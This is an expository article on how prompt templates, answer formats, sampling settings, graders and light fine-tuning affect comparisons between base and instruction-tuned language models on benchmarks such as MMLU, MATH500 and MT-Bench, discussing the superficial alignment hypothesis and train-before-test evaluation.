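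Luan and colleagues tested both forms, letters and full answers, on training checkpoints from two small models. A useful test should give scores that mostly rise as training continues, so they calculated the rank correlation between score and training step. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation on MMLU was 0.637 with letters and 0.845 with full answers. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the correlations were 0.382 and 0.778. The advantage of full answers on MMLU nearly disappeared for the 2-billion-parameter model, at 0.795 with letters and 0.834 with full answers, and on a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, letters gave steadier scores.

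That fits Qian and colleagues' finding that letters became more competitive as models grew. It also fits *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an open standard for testing language models that specifies the prompt layout, the solved examples and any correction for answer length. *OLMES* supports ranking full answers for smaller base models, which need that form, and using option letters for larger models that can use them.

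*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows OLMES in scoring every model both by the letter it picks and by how it ranks the full answers, then keeping the better result, so nobody has to guess in advance which format suits a model. A weak model therefore doesn't score zero just because it has trouble answering with letters. A strong model can still be tested with all the options in view, which it needs for a question like "Which of these is the largest?", because a model that ranks full answers one at a time doesn't see the other options.

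Keeping the better of two results inflates scores slightly, because luck helps to decide which one is better. If a model's true accuracy is the same both ways, and each measurement has an independent standard error of $s$, the higher result will on average be too high by

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx0.56\,s$$

With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 50%, $s$ is about 1.6 points, so the inflation is about 0.9 points. It will usually be smaller because both forms use the same questions. The inflation is minor compared with the failures that the rule prevents, provided that the tuned model gets the same two chances.

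### The template that took Qwen2.5-Math to zero

Some base models do best without a template. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 mathematics questions and used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as an attempt to answer or a mere continuation of the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time when given only the question.

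The researchers then tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five sets of mathematics problems. One template, from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, describes a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers, with tags around each part. The other uses Qwen's chat markers and an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer. The models always picked the most likely token at each step and could write up to 3,000 tokens.

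| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH500 (%) | 1.5B, average (%) | 7B, MATH500 (%) | 7B, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| No template | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

Under the R1 template, the 7-billion-parameter model failed almost every problem on all five tests. Without the template, it solved more than two thirds of MATH500. It did much worse with four solved examples in the prompt, the traditional way to help a base model, than with the question alone.

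Liu and colleagues suspect that this comes from the pretraining data, in which Qwen's developers included question-and-answer pairs from chat models. If the developers joined each question directly to its answer, a bare question would be the prompt that most resembles the training data. Luan and colleagues' results are consistent with this hypothesis. With only an instruction, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 44.34, about ten times the score of Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which Liu and colleagues call a nearly pure base model, had the lowest answering rate without a template. Removing the template is therefore good advice for Qwen2.5 but not for base models in general.

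The template also affects how much later training seems to achieve. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning under each of the three prompts. Given a suitable set of problems, all three versions reached an average of about 40%. That is about 32 points above the model's score before this training with the R1 template, but only about 7 points above its score with no template. Most of the 32-point gain is therefore recovery of performance that the R1 template had suppressed.

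### Baselines that were too low

Researchers who report a gain from training have little reason to look hard for a better prompt for the starting model. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score varies by about 20 points with the sampling method in Karan and Du's tests, and by nearly as much with the prompt in Liu and colleagues' results, even excluding the R1 template.

Some much-discussed work from 2025 claimed that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning with random rewards, with a single training example, or with the model's own confidence as the reward. One baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this work was 49% on MATH500, while several other evaluations put the model at about 64%. Choosing a better temperature, adding a few examples to the prompt or extracting answers more carefully might therefore raise the score from 49% to 64% without any training.

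The low baselines leave the claims without enough support, but they don't show that the claims are false. Qwen's developers themselves reported 55.4% with four solved examples, which makes 49% look less like a mistake. However, they used the full MATH test and not the 500-problem subset, so the figures aren't directly comparable. More importantly, a better set-up might also raise the trained model's score. If it added 15 points to both models' scores, the reported gain would be unchanged. Deciding this requires testing both models in the same way, which outsiders cannot do when the trained weights are not public.

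Chance adds to the uncertainty on small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem, its score in a single run has a standard deviation of about 7 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{30}}\approx0.073$$

The spread will be smaller if the model reliably solves some problems and reliably fails others. But a gain of a few points from one run with one random seed is still weak evidence that training had any effect.

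Fixing the answer format can also look like better reasoning in models that are already tuned. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, re-examined a method in which a small network selects which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. They found that under the original prompt, the method gained only by repairing badly formatted answers, and that one fixed arrangement of layers for every question repaired them better. With a prompt that already produced the right format, the small network always selected the ordinary order of layers first, so the method gained nothing on the first try.

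### Tuned models can get the worse test

Westerhoff and colleagues also found that chat templates lowered the scores of all six tuned models they tested, even though the templates should suit such models. Each model answered 200 mathematics problems with the same wording, once as plain text and once inside its template.

| Tuned model | Plain text (%) | Chat template (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 |
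| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.5 | 2.5 |

The difference for Qwen3 8B is one problem, but the differences for Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.2 3B are far too large to be chance. The most likely cause is the 50-token limit on every answer, which is less than about 40 words. A model that explains its reasoning first, as chat models tend to do, may reach the limit before it gives an answer.

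Even without the template, raising the length limit from 50 to 1,024 tokens increased Qwen3 32B's score from 5.6% to 37.0% on the hardest of five levels of problems, and from 16.6% to 70.6% on the second-hardest. With 50 tokens, three quarters of its outputs on the hardest level contained no boxed answer. The template results are therefore not good evidence that chat templates harm mathematical ability, since the test allowed almost no room for working.

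A similar problem affects the largest reported leads for base models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* reports that Llama 3 70B scores 90.82% zero-shot on GSM8K as a base model and 58.15% after tuning, a gap of 32.67 points. These are pass@20 scores, but the paper used different methods to produce the 20 answers for base and tuned models.

For the base models, they started 20 answers with 20 different first tokens and then always picked the likeliest next one. This guarantees some variety. For the tuned models, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05, which raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power of 20. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. At this temperature, the ratio between them becomes

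$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{20}\approx3{,}300$$

so the model would choose the second token about once in 3,300 times. Many of the tuned models' 20 answers must have been near copies of one another, which wastes most of what pass@20 offers.

The output requirements also differed. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into a JSON object, which a program then read. The base models could write freely, and a small language model extracted the first answer it found. The researchers had good reasons for helping the base models, but the experiment therefore compares two whole procedures. They partly acknowledge this by leaving tests of tuned models with the same sampling method for future work.

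Some of the tuned models' scores are hard to believe as measures of arithmetic ability. Tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.84% on GSM8K without examples, while tuned Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 67.63%. With eight solved examples in the prompt, Kimi-K2 scored 95.83%. The paper concludes that tuned models rely on examples to reason. It seems more likely that the larger models could already do the arithmetic and that something about the zero-shot format made the scoring program miss their answers. If the researchers sampled in the same way with the eight examples, low variety between samples can't be the main reason for the low zero-shot scores.

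Those examples removed most of the gap but did not reverse it. The paper's introduction describes the tuned models as superior in the few-shot test, but in its detailed results the base versions of Llama 3 70B and Kimi-K2 are ahead by 3.9 and 2.1 points.

### A different grader and a different winner

The same paper compares two programs for grading MATH-500 outputs, a standard grader and Math-Verify. Both try to recognise equivalent ways of writing an answer. The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's.

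| Model | Standard grader (points) | Math-Verify (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Tuning appears to have lowered Qwen3 14B's score by more than 50 problems out of 500 with the standard grader, but the difference is only four problems with Math-Verify. Switching to Math-Verify raised the tuned model's score from 78.0% to 84.4% and lowered the base model's from 88.8% to 85.2%, so each grader accepted some answers that the other rejected.

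Neither program grades reliably. In examples the researchers checked by hand, Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a slightly different LaTeX command for the fraction, and both programs rejected "C" when the reference answer was the same letter in brackets. The −0.8 figure is therefore not a reliable measure of the gap. A gap of 10 points may be due entirely to the grading, but Llama 3 3B gained more than 30 points from tuning under either program, which is much too large a gain for disagreement between the programs to explain.

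The paper also reports that tuned models did much worse on problems altered to make familiar solution methods fail. Tuned Qwen3 14B's score fell by 38.2 points under the standard grader but by only 16.3 under Math-Verify. Part of the drop is probably real, since the score fell under both graders. The paper gives scores on the altered problems only for tuned models, so it can't show that tuning made them more fragile.

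The results on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, need even more caution. Base models led overall in six of eight pairs, but some of the published scores look like errors. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores, to two decimal places, in six of the seven categories, although their GSM8K scores are far apart (86.50% and 56.71%). In every category, the score for Qwen3 8B base without an example also matches that for Qwen3-0.6B base with one example. Different models would hardly ever produce such matches, so files or rows were probably mixed up.

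Luck may have helped the base models here too. Qwen3-0.6B base scored 93.33% in the diagnosis category, where the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 68.33%. Many clinical scores are small whole numbers, and a program that guessed at random between 0 and 9 would hit the right one at least once in 20 tries about 88% of the time. A varied set of poor answers could therefore beat 20 copies of one careful but mistaken answer. The paper is decent evidence that large base models can often produce a right answer in 20 tries, which agrees with the results on repeated sampling, but poor evidence that they calculate better than tuned models.

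### Same format or best format

Researchers disagree about how to make such comparisons fair. Some give both models the same prompt, so that any difference must come from the weights. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did this with 41 open models. It tested whether the models could work out where a character would wrongly expect to find something, by comparing the probabilities of two locations. The researchers conceded that sentence completion might disadvantage tuned models, so they retested 21 of them with questions in each model's own template.

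Some evidence suggests that identical prompts make it easier to compare the weights themselves. *LLM DNA* (2025) uses models' outputs to infer which models are related. Removing the chat templates improved its accuracy by 1% to 3%, and the paper describes this as a fairer comparison. It may well be fairer for tracing a model's ancestry, where a template is a distraction, but an identical prompt can be unfair for measuring ability because it may resemble one model's training data more than the other's.

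The alternative is to give each model a prompt that suits it. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete, and used a chat template for every model that had one. It did not tailor the prompts further to individual models, in order to keep the comparison simple.

A more informative design tests both models in both formats, as *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does. Its main comparison uses plain text for the base model and the chat template for the tuned model, and the other two combinations serve as controls. Invented accuracies show why they are worth the trouble:

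| | Plain text (%) | Chat template (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 20 |
| Tuned model | 55 | 75 |

Tuning seems to have lowered the score by 5 points if both models receive plain text, and to have raised it by 55 if both receive the template. If each receives its usual format, the gain is 15. All three figures are correct, so a paper could support almost any view of tuning by reporting only one. The 15-point difference is closest to what users would notice. The base model's low score inside the template indicates that most of the 55 points reflect its unfamiliarity with the template's markers.

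Sometimes the prompt format affects the size of a difference but not its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5 models' preferences matched a reference ranking. The tuned models matched it better than their base models at every size, with both plain prompts and chat templates. But the template greatly increased the measured margin for the tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the direction of the result is more reliable than any single figure for its size.

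A weakness of giving each model its best format is that testers can only use the best one they found. Someone who tries 20 prompts on the base model and one on the tuned model will favour the base model. Similarly, two hours of work on a prefix was probably too little to show what GPT-3 could do. A fair search would try the same number of prompts for each model, choose between them using questions kept out of the test, and let both models write enough to finish their answers.

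Chan and colleagues object that even a well-chosen prompt doesn't turn a base model's text into an attempt at a correct answer. They draw a comparison with an image classifier trained to separate benign from malignant tumours. If researchers tested it on guessing patients' gender and it did worse with older patients, they would learn nothing about how a classifier trained on gender would behave. Similarly, they argue, mistakes in a base model's reasoning need not carry over to its tuned version, because developers train the two for different purposes.

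They accept that good prompting can make a base model follow instructions, but say that researchers must show it has worked before drawing conclusions about reasoning. They also accept that base models' scores help predict how well the models will do after tuning.

The objection is convincing for failures but less so for successes. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0 on a logic test clearly didn't measure its ability at logic. But while training never rewards a tumour classifier for information about gender, it does reward a base model for predicting the last line of a worked solution, and the surest way to predict that line is to get the answer right. Calling the answers accidental doesn't explain how Llama 3.1 70B solves hundreds of varied problems after seeing a few examples.

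A correct answer is therefore good evidence of ability if the model is unlikely to have guessed it, copied it from the prompt or memorised it. But a wrong answer is weak evidence of inability until the model has also failed with other reasonable prompts and a grader that can read its output. This also applies to tuned models. Qwen3 32B's 1% inside its own chat template and Qwen2.5-Math's 0% with the R1 template are both weak evidence of how well those models can do mathematics.

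## Giving the base model examples or a little training

Better prompts and grading recover part of a base model's ability. Several research groups have studied how much more a few sample answers or a short round of training can recover. These methods make base models respond to requests much as an assistant would, but the models usually still perform worse than fully tuned models. On mathematics, scores keep rising with more training, which makes it hard to tell whether training reveals an ability or adds one.

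### One thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of these examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They wanted the prompts to vary but the responses to share the style of a helpful assistant.

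Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. LIMA's response won or tied 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use when responding to people. A thousand examples can hardly contain the knowledge needed to answer 300 varied questions, so most of it must have come from pretraining.

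The comparison provides less evidence about abilities such as reasoning. All five models compared with LIMA were also tuned, so the study shows that a little tuning can compete with a lot, but it doesn't measure how much LIMA improved on its base model. People judged the answers to open-ended requests by preference, and they can miss errors in a fluent answer. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing only the number of training examples brought little benefit, but ChatGPT rated those answers for helpfulness. Scores on a test with checkable answers might not level off so early.

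### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in the models' choices of token. They had a tuned model answer a question $q$, always picking its most likely token. At each position $t$, they gave the base model the question and everything the tuned model had written so far, and found where the tuned model's next token $o_t$ ranked in

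$$P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})$$

Across 1,000 questions, the tuned model's token was also the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Results were similar for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, two built on Llama 2 and one on Mistral. Most tokens outside the top three related to style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The two models disagreed more often near the start of an answer. In one example, the base model would have named the right dog breed, the Chihuahua, once the answer had begun "Thank you for asking! The".

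These figures make the two models look more alike than their outputs would be. If disagreements were spread evenly, a base model writing alone would depart from the tuned model's answer after about $1/0.223\approx4.5$ tokens. In the experiment, the base model continued from the tuned model's text after every disagreement. Some of the agreement late in an answer could therefore reflect decisions the tuned model had already made, such as how to approach a problem.

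A small share of tokens can also determine whether an answer is correct. A 200-token solution with one wrong digit agrees with the correct solution on 99.5% of its tokens. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change could be very complicated. The token comparison is good evidence that a base model holds much of the knowledge in a tuned model's answers, but weaker evidence that tuning adds nothing important.

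### Three examples in the prompt

If tuning mainly teaches style, a prompt might supply it instead. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt that describes a good assistant and gives three sample questions with answers. The answers acknowledge the question, set out the main points in detail and finish with a summary. On the researchers' own set of 1,000 instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat.

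The result did not hold up well on other models and another test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers could also test the base version of GPT-4 through an OpenAI research programme.

| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
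|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Of the nine models tested, only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1 had base versions that scored higher than their tuned versions on the first answer. Both models had been in Lin and colleagues' original study, and their tuned versions were also fairly weak. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model improved by 1.59 points on the first answer, while the base model with URIAL improved by only 0.10.

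The follow-up scores partly reflect the prompt, whose examples each contain only one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though Mistral 7B v0.2 gained only 0.13. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar effect in training, where adding 30 dialogues greatly improved LIMA's conversations.

Some of URIAL's apparent success came from its sampling settings, which always pick the most likely token but penalise repetition. With these settings and no examples, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.52 on the first answer. URIAL raised this to 6.99, compared with 8.06 for the tuned version, so the examples closed about a third of the remaining gap. Adding three examples selected by an automatic search raised the score to 7.43. That score is probably inflated, because the search chose examples for their effect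 on MT-Bench, the same benchmark used to measure the improvement. Scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 randomly chosen examples.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned base models on the same examples they had put in prompts. With high-quality data, the two methods scored almost identically on the first answer, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. The official tuned models' lead on first answers may therefore come more from the amount and kind of their training than from any basic weakness of prompting.

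### Poetry, chess and three hand-written rules

Zhao and colleagues found that base models did almost as well when the prompt contained the three sample answers without their questions as when it contained the full examples (6.94 versus 6.99 for Mistral, and 6.83 versus 6.95 for Llama 3.1 8B). Pairing each question with the wrong answer lowered the scores much more, to 5.04 for Mistral and 5.69 for Llama.

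Hewitt and colleagues found something similar in training. They fine-tuned base models on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank. They also fine-tuned base models on single narrow tasks, such as writing a poem from its title. They then compared each model head-to-head on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, against the same base model tuned on LIMA with the instructions included.

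| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B, win rate (%) | OLMo-7B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poetry | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three rules, no training | 24.4 | not tested |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poetry, but in its results table that is the figure for mathematics.)

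When asked how US states got their names, the model tuned on poetry replied in ordinary prose. The model tuned on mathematics also answered normal questions, though it tended to finish with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. The exception was the model tuned on chess, which responded to almost everything with a list of moves. This may be because nearly all chess games open in one of a few ways, which makes the opening very easy to learn.

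To explain these results, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model gives the response paired with an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The Llama-2-7B base model did so 80.4% of the time and its tuned version 77.4%, so the base model could already match answers to requests. It failed to answer because it gave other kinds of text, such as another question, a higher probability than any answer. Training that makes answers in general more likely could fix this without teaching the model which answer belongs to which request.

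The researchers then wrote an adjustment by hand. At each step, it gives every token $w$ a score $r(w,x)$ that depends on the text so far, $x$, and changes the base model's probabilities to

$$p(w\mid x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,e^{r(w,x)}$$

Three rules determine the score:

- The token that ends the response gains $15n/250$ after $n$ tokens. Its weight is multiplied by about 400 after 100 tokens and by about 160,000 after 200, so the model soon stops.
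- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score throughout. "I" gets −5, which divides its weight by about 150, because base models often used it to begin a mistaken refusal. "Should" and the angle brackets of the chat template also lose weight, while list markers, line breaks and the exclamation mark gain a little.
- Any token already in the response loses 1.5, which cuts its weight to about a fifth and discourages repetition.

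These rules don't depend on what the user asked, but they still raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one of them lowered it to between 10.4% and 16.3%. Much of the base model's deficit must therefore have come from failing to stop, repeating itself or starting badly.

But a win rate of 24.4% means about three losses for every win, whereas equal models would each win 50%. The opponent was also modest, tuned on only 1,030 examples with no preference training. It was not Llama-2-chat, Meta's own tuned version. Hewitt and colleagues treat a win rate above 10% as a sign of reasonable responses, a much lower standard than parity. They printed three of the adjusted model's answers without selecting the best, and judged only one, on how to play kickball, really good. When asked about the names of US states, the model began with the country's size and population.

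The rules also contain some human knowledge about assistants, because the researchers adjusted them by hand on 56 practice instructions. Instruction data in pretraining may also have helped. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers had not deliberately included such data, and the training experiments gave similar results on both models.

### Where more training keeps helping

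The experiments so far mostly measure how good an answer looks to a judge. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of particular tasks and used tests with objective scores. For mathematics, code, instruction following and questions that need several steps, performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

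$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ varies with the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, for example, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.6. A curve like this has no point at which the model is simply "aligned", although it must flatten eventually because no score can exceed 100%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the errors of Llama 3 models. After 100 examples, the models had learned most of what they would learn about the required format, but their reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added the rest of the data. This supports the idea that style is quick to learn, though it seriously weakens the claim that a few examples are enough.

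One experiment compared Llama 3 8B tuned on LIMA's general examples with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples from the task itself.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data (%) | Accuracy, task data (%) | GPT-4o prefers LIMA model (%) | GPT-4o prefers task model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.24 |
| SubQA (several-step questions) | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 |

On GSM8K, GPT-4o as judge overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA model, which scored less than a third as well as the task-trained model. Their accuracies imply that only the task-trained model was right on at least 31.8% of the questions. GPT-4o failed to prefer the LIMA model on at most 15.6%, so it must have chosen a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16%. The true share could be lower if the grading program missed some correct answers in the LIMA model's chattier style. Even so, this is a good reason not to judge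 mathematical ability by win rates, including those that support the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Training may improve reasoning only by making occasional successes reliable, as RLVR often does, so better reasoning after training does not prove that the ability is new. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that models either improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively. One of their results shows how large the second effect can be. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Tuning the model on multi-step questions, with no information about those events, raised its accuracy on direct questions about them from 8% to 32%. The model cannot have learned the news from that training, so it must have become better at guessing or at using related facts.

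Part of the dispute comes from the wording of the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that its supporters and critics have used undefined terms in different ways. Some supporters point to how little data tuning needs, others to how few weights have to change, and others to what prompting can do alone. The paper proposes measuring a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help. It reports that reaching the same strong performance takes a far shorter program with a tuned model than with a pretrained one. On this account, tuning can make an ability much easier to reach even if pretraining had already made it reachable.

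### Whether both models succeed on the same tasks

If pretraining limits what a tuned model can do, the tuned model should be good at the tasks its base model can do with examples and bad at the rest. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this by tuning 90 models from Llama 2 and Mistral base models. Their instruction data came from 37 of the public tasks used for FLAN, and their tests included tasks outside that set. They gave the base models worked examples and the tuned models only the instruction.

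Across tasks, the instruction-tuned model's scores correlated significantly with those of the base model when it was given examples, though the tasks in the tuning data also had some influence. Without examples, the base model scored near chance. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits tuned models much as it limits base models.

A correlation is not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. For example, if a base model scored 20, 40 and 60 on three tasks and its tuned version scored 50, 70 and 90, the correlation would be perfect even though tuning had added 30 points on every task. Some tasks are harder than others for almost any model, so the scores of two unrelated models might also correlate. Comparing each tuned model with base models from other families as well as its own would help separate the effect of a shared origin from that of task difficulty. The researchers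 reasonably avoided comparing the scores directly because the tuned models had seen far more examples, but this leaves open how much tuning contributed.

### Training every model before the test

Another way to handle unequal preparation is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) propose in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish training on the test's actual questions, which is cheating, from training on the kind of task the test contains. Training on the kind of task is legitimate and increasingly common, but it makes models with different training hard to compare.

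Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mainly used the extra training to compare newer and older models. Before it, newer models seemed to score higher on MMLU for the same amount of pretraining computation. After it, both groups followed the same trend, so the newer models' advantage probably came from having practised similar tasks. This matters for base models too, since some newer ones have seen instruction data in mid-training and others have not.

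The method depends heavily on the choice of training data. For MMLU, the available training questions are mostly about reading comprehension, while the test is about general knowledge. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A tester could make the same base model look strong or weak through the choice of dataset.

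Wang and Heckel replace the training set with reinforcement learning in two stages. The first uses a single question with a known answer, which shows the model what form a response should take. The second uses the test questions without their answers. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and the program rewards those that agree with the most common answer. When the researchers changed the first-stage question, accuracy on MATH500 varied by less than 1 point.

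The first stage can be essential. On a set of hospital cases, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with only the second stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, so they nearly always agreed, but its accuracy was 25%. The method also suits only tasks where agreement is a useful sign of correctness, which excludes most code. Although the models were trained on test questions, they did almost as well on held-out MATH500 questions as on those they had trained on.

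With this preparation, large gaps nearly disappeared. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points in published scores, but by almost nothing after all the models had the extra training. The table compares a mathematics-oriented version of Llama 3.2 3B with Oat-Zero, which was trained from it with reinforcement learning.

| Model | MATH500, published (%) | MATH500, after training (%) | OlympiadBench, published (%) | OlympiadBench, after training (%) |
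|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Oat-Zero | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The published scores come from the models' original papers, where the prompts and sampling may have differed. That would help explain why Oat-Zero seems to get worse with more training. A base score of 0.6% also looks like a failure of the prompt or format, so better prompting might have closed much of the gap without any training. The scores after training are more comparable, because Wang and Heckel tested all the models the same way.

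### When training adds ability

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. But their preparation is a substantial round of reinforcement learning. The second stage lasts 300 steps, with four questions per step and 32 responses per question, for a total of 38,400 responses. Each of the 60 AIME questions would come up about 20 times. Many of the tuned models became good at mathematics through reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the preparation gave the base model some of this training too. The base and tuned models' scores could converge because the base model had caught up on training.

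The reward signal is evidence for Wang and Heckel's interpretation. Training rewards the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. If 12 of 32 responses give the correct answer and the others are scattered, the model learns to give the correct answer more often. Apart from the one in the first stage, the program never supplies a correct answer that the model had not already produced. Practice on one problem may still improve the model's work on another, so this doesn't prove that every gain came from abilities the model already had, but training is unlikely to have given it much new knowledge.

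Fine-tuning on written solutions has no such restriction, because the solutions can contain methods and facts the model lacks. The number of examples used can also change whether a tester concludes that a model has an ability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) looked for the stage of pretraining at which models begin to do better than chance. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, even the earliest checkpoint in the study did better than chance after fine-tuning on all the available data. With less data, only later checkpoints did.

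Some differences also remain after both models get the same preparation. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions still outperformed their base models after both received Wang and Heckel's training. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve, and it suggests that preparing models equally does not erase every gap between them.

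*Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) recommends training models before testing to estimate what they could achieve after adaptation, and testing them directly to measure how ready they are to use now. A company choosing a base model to fine-tune needs the first measurement, while someone who will use the model as it is needs the second. Researchers would need to report scores after several amounts of training to distinguish abilities that training reveals from those it adds. A base model that catches up after ten examples probably had most of the ability already, but one that needs ten thousand may have learned it from them.
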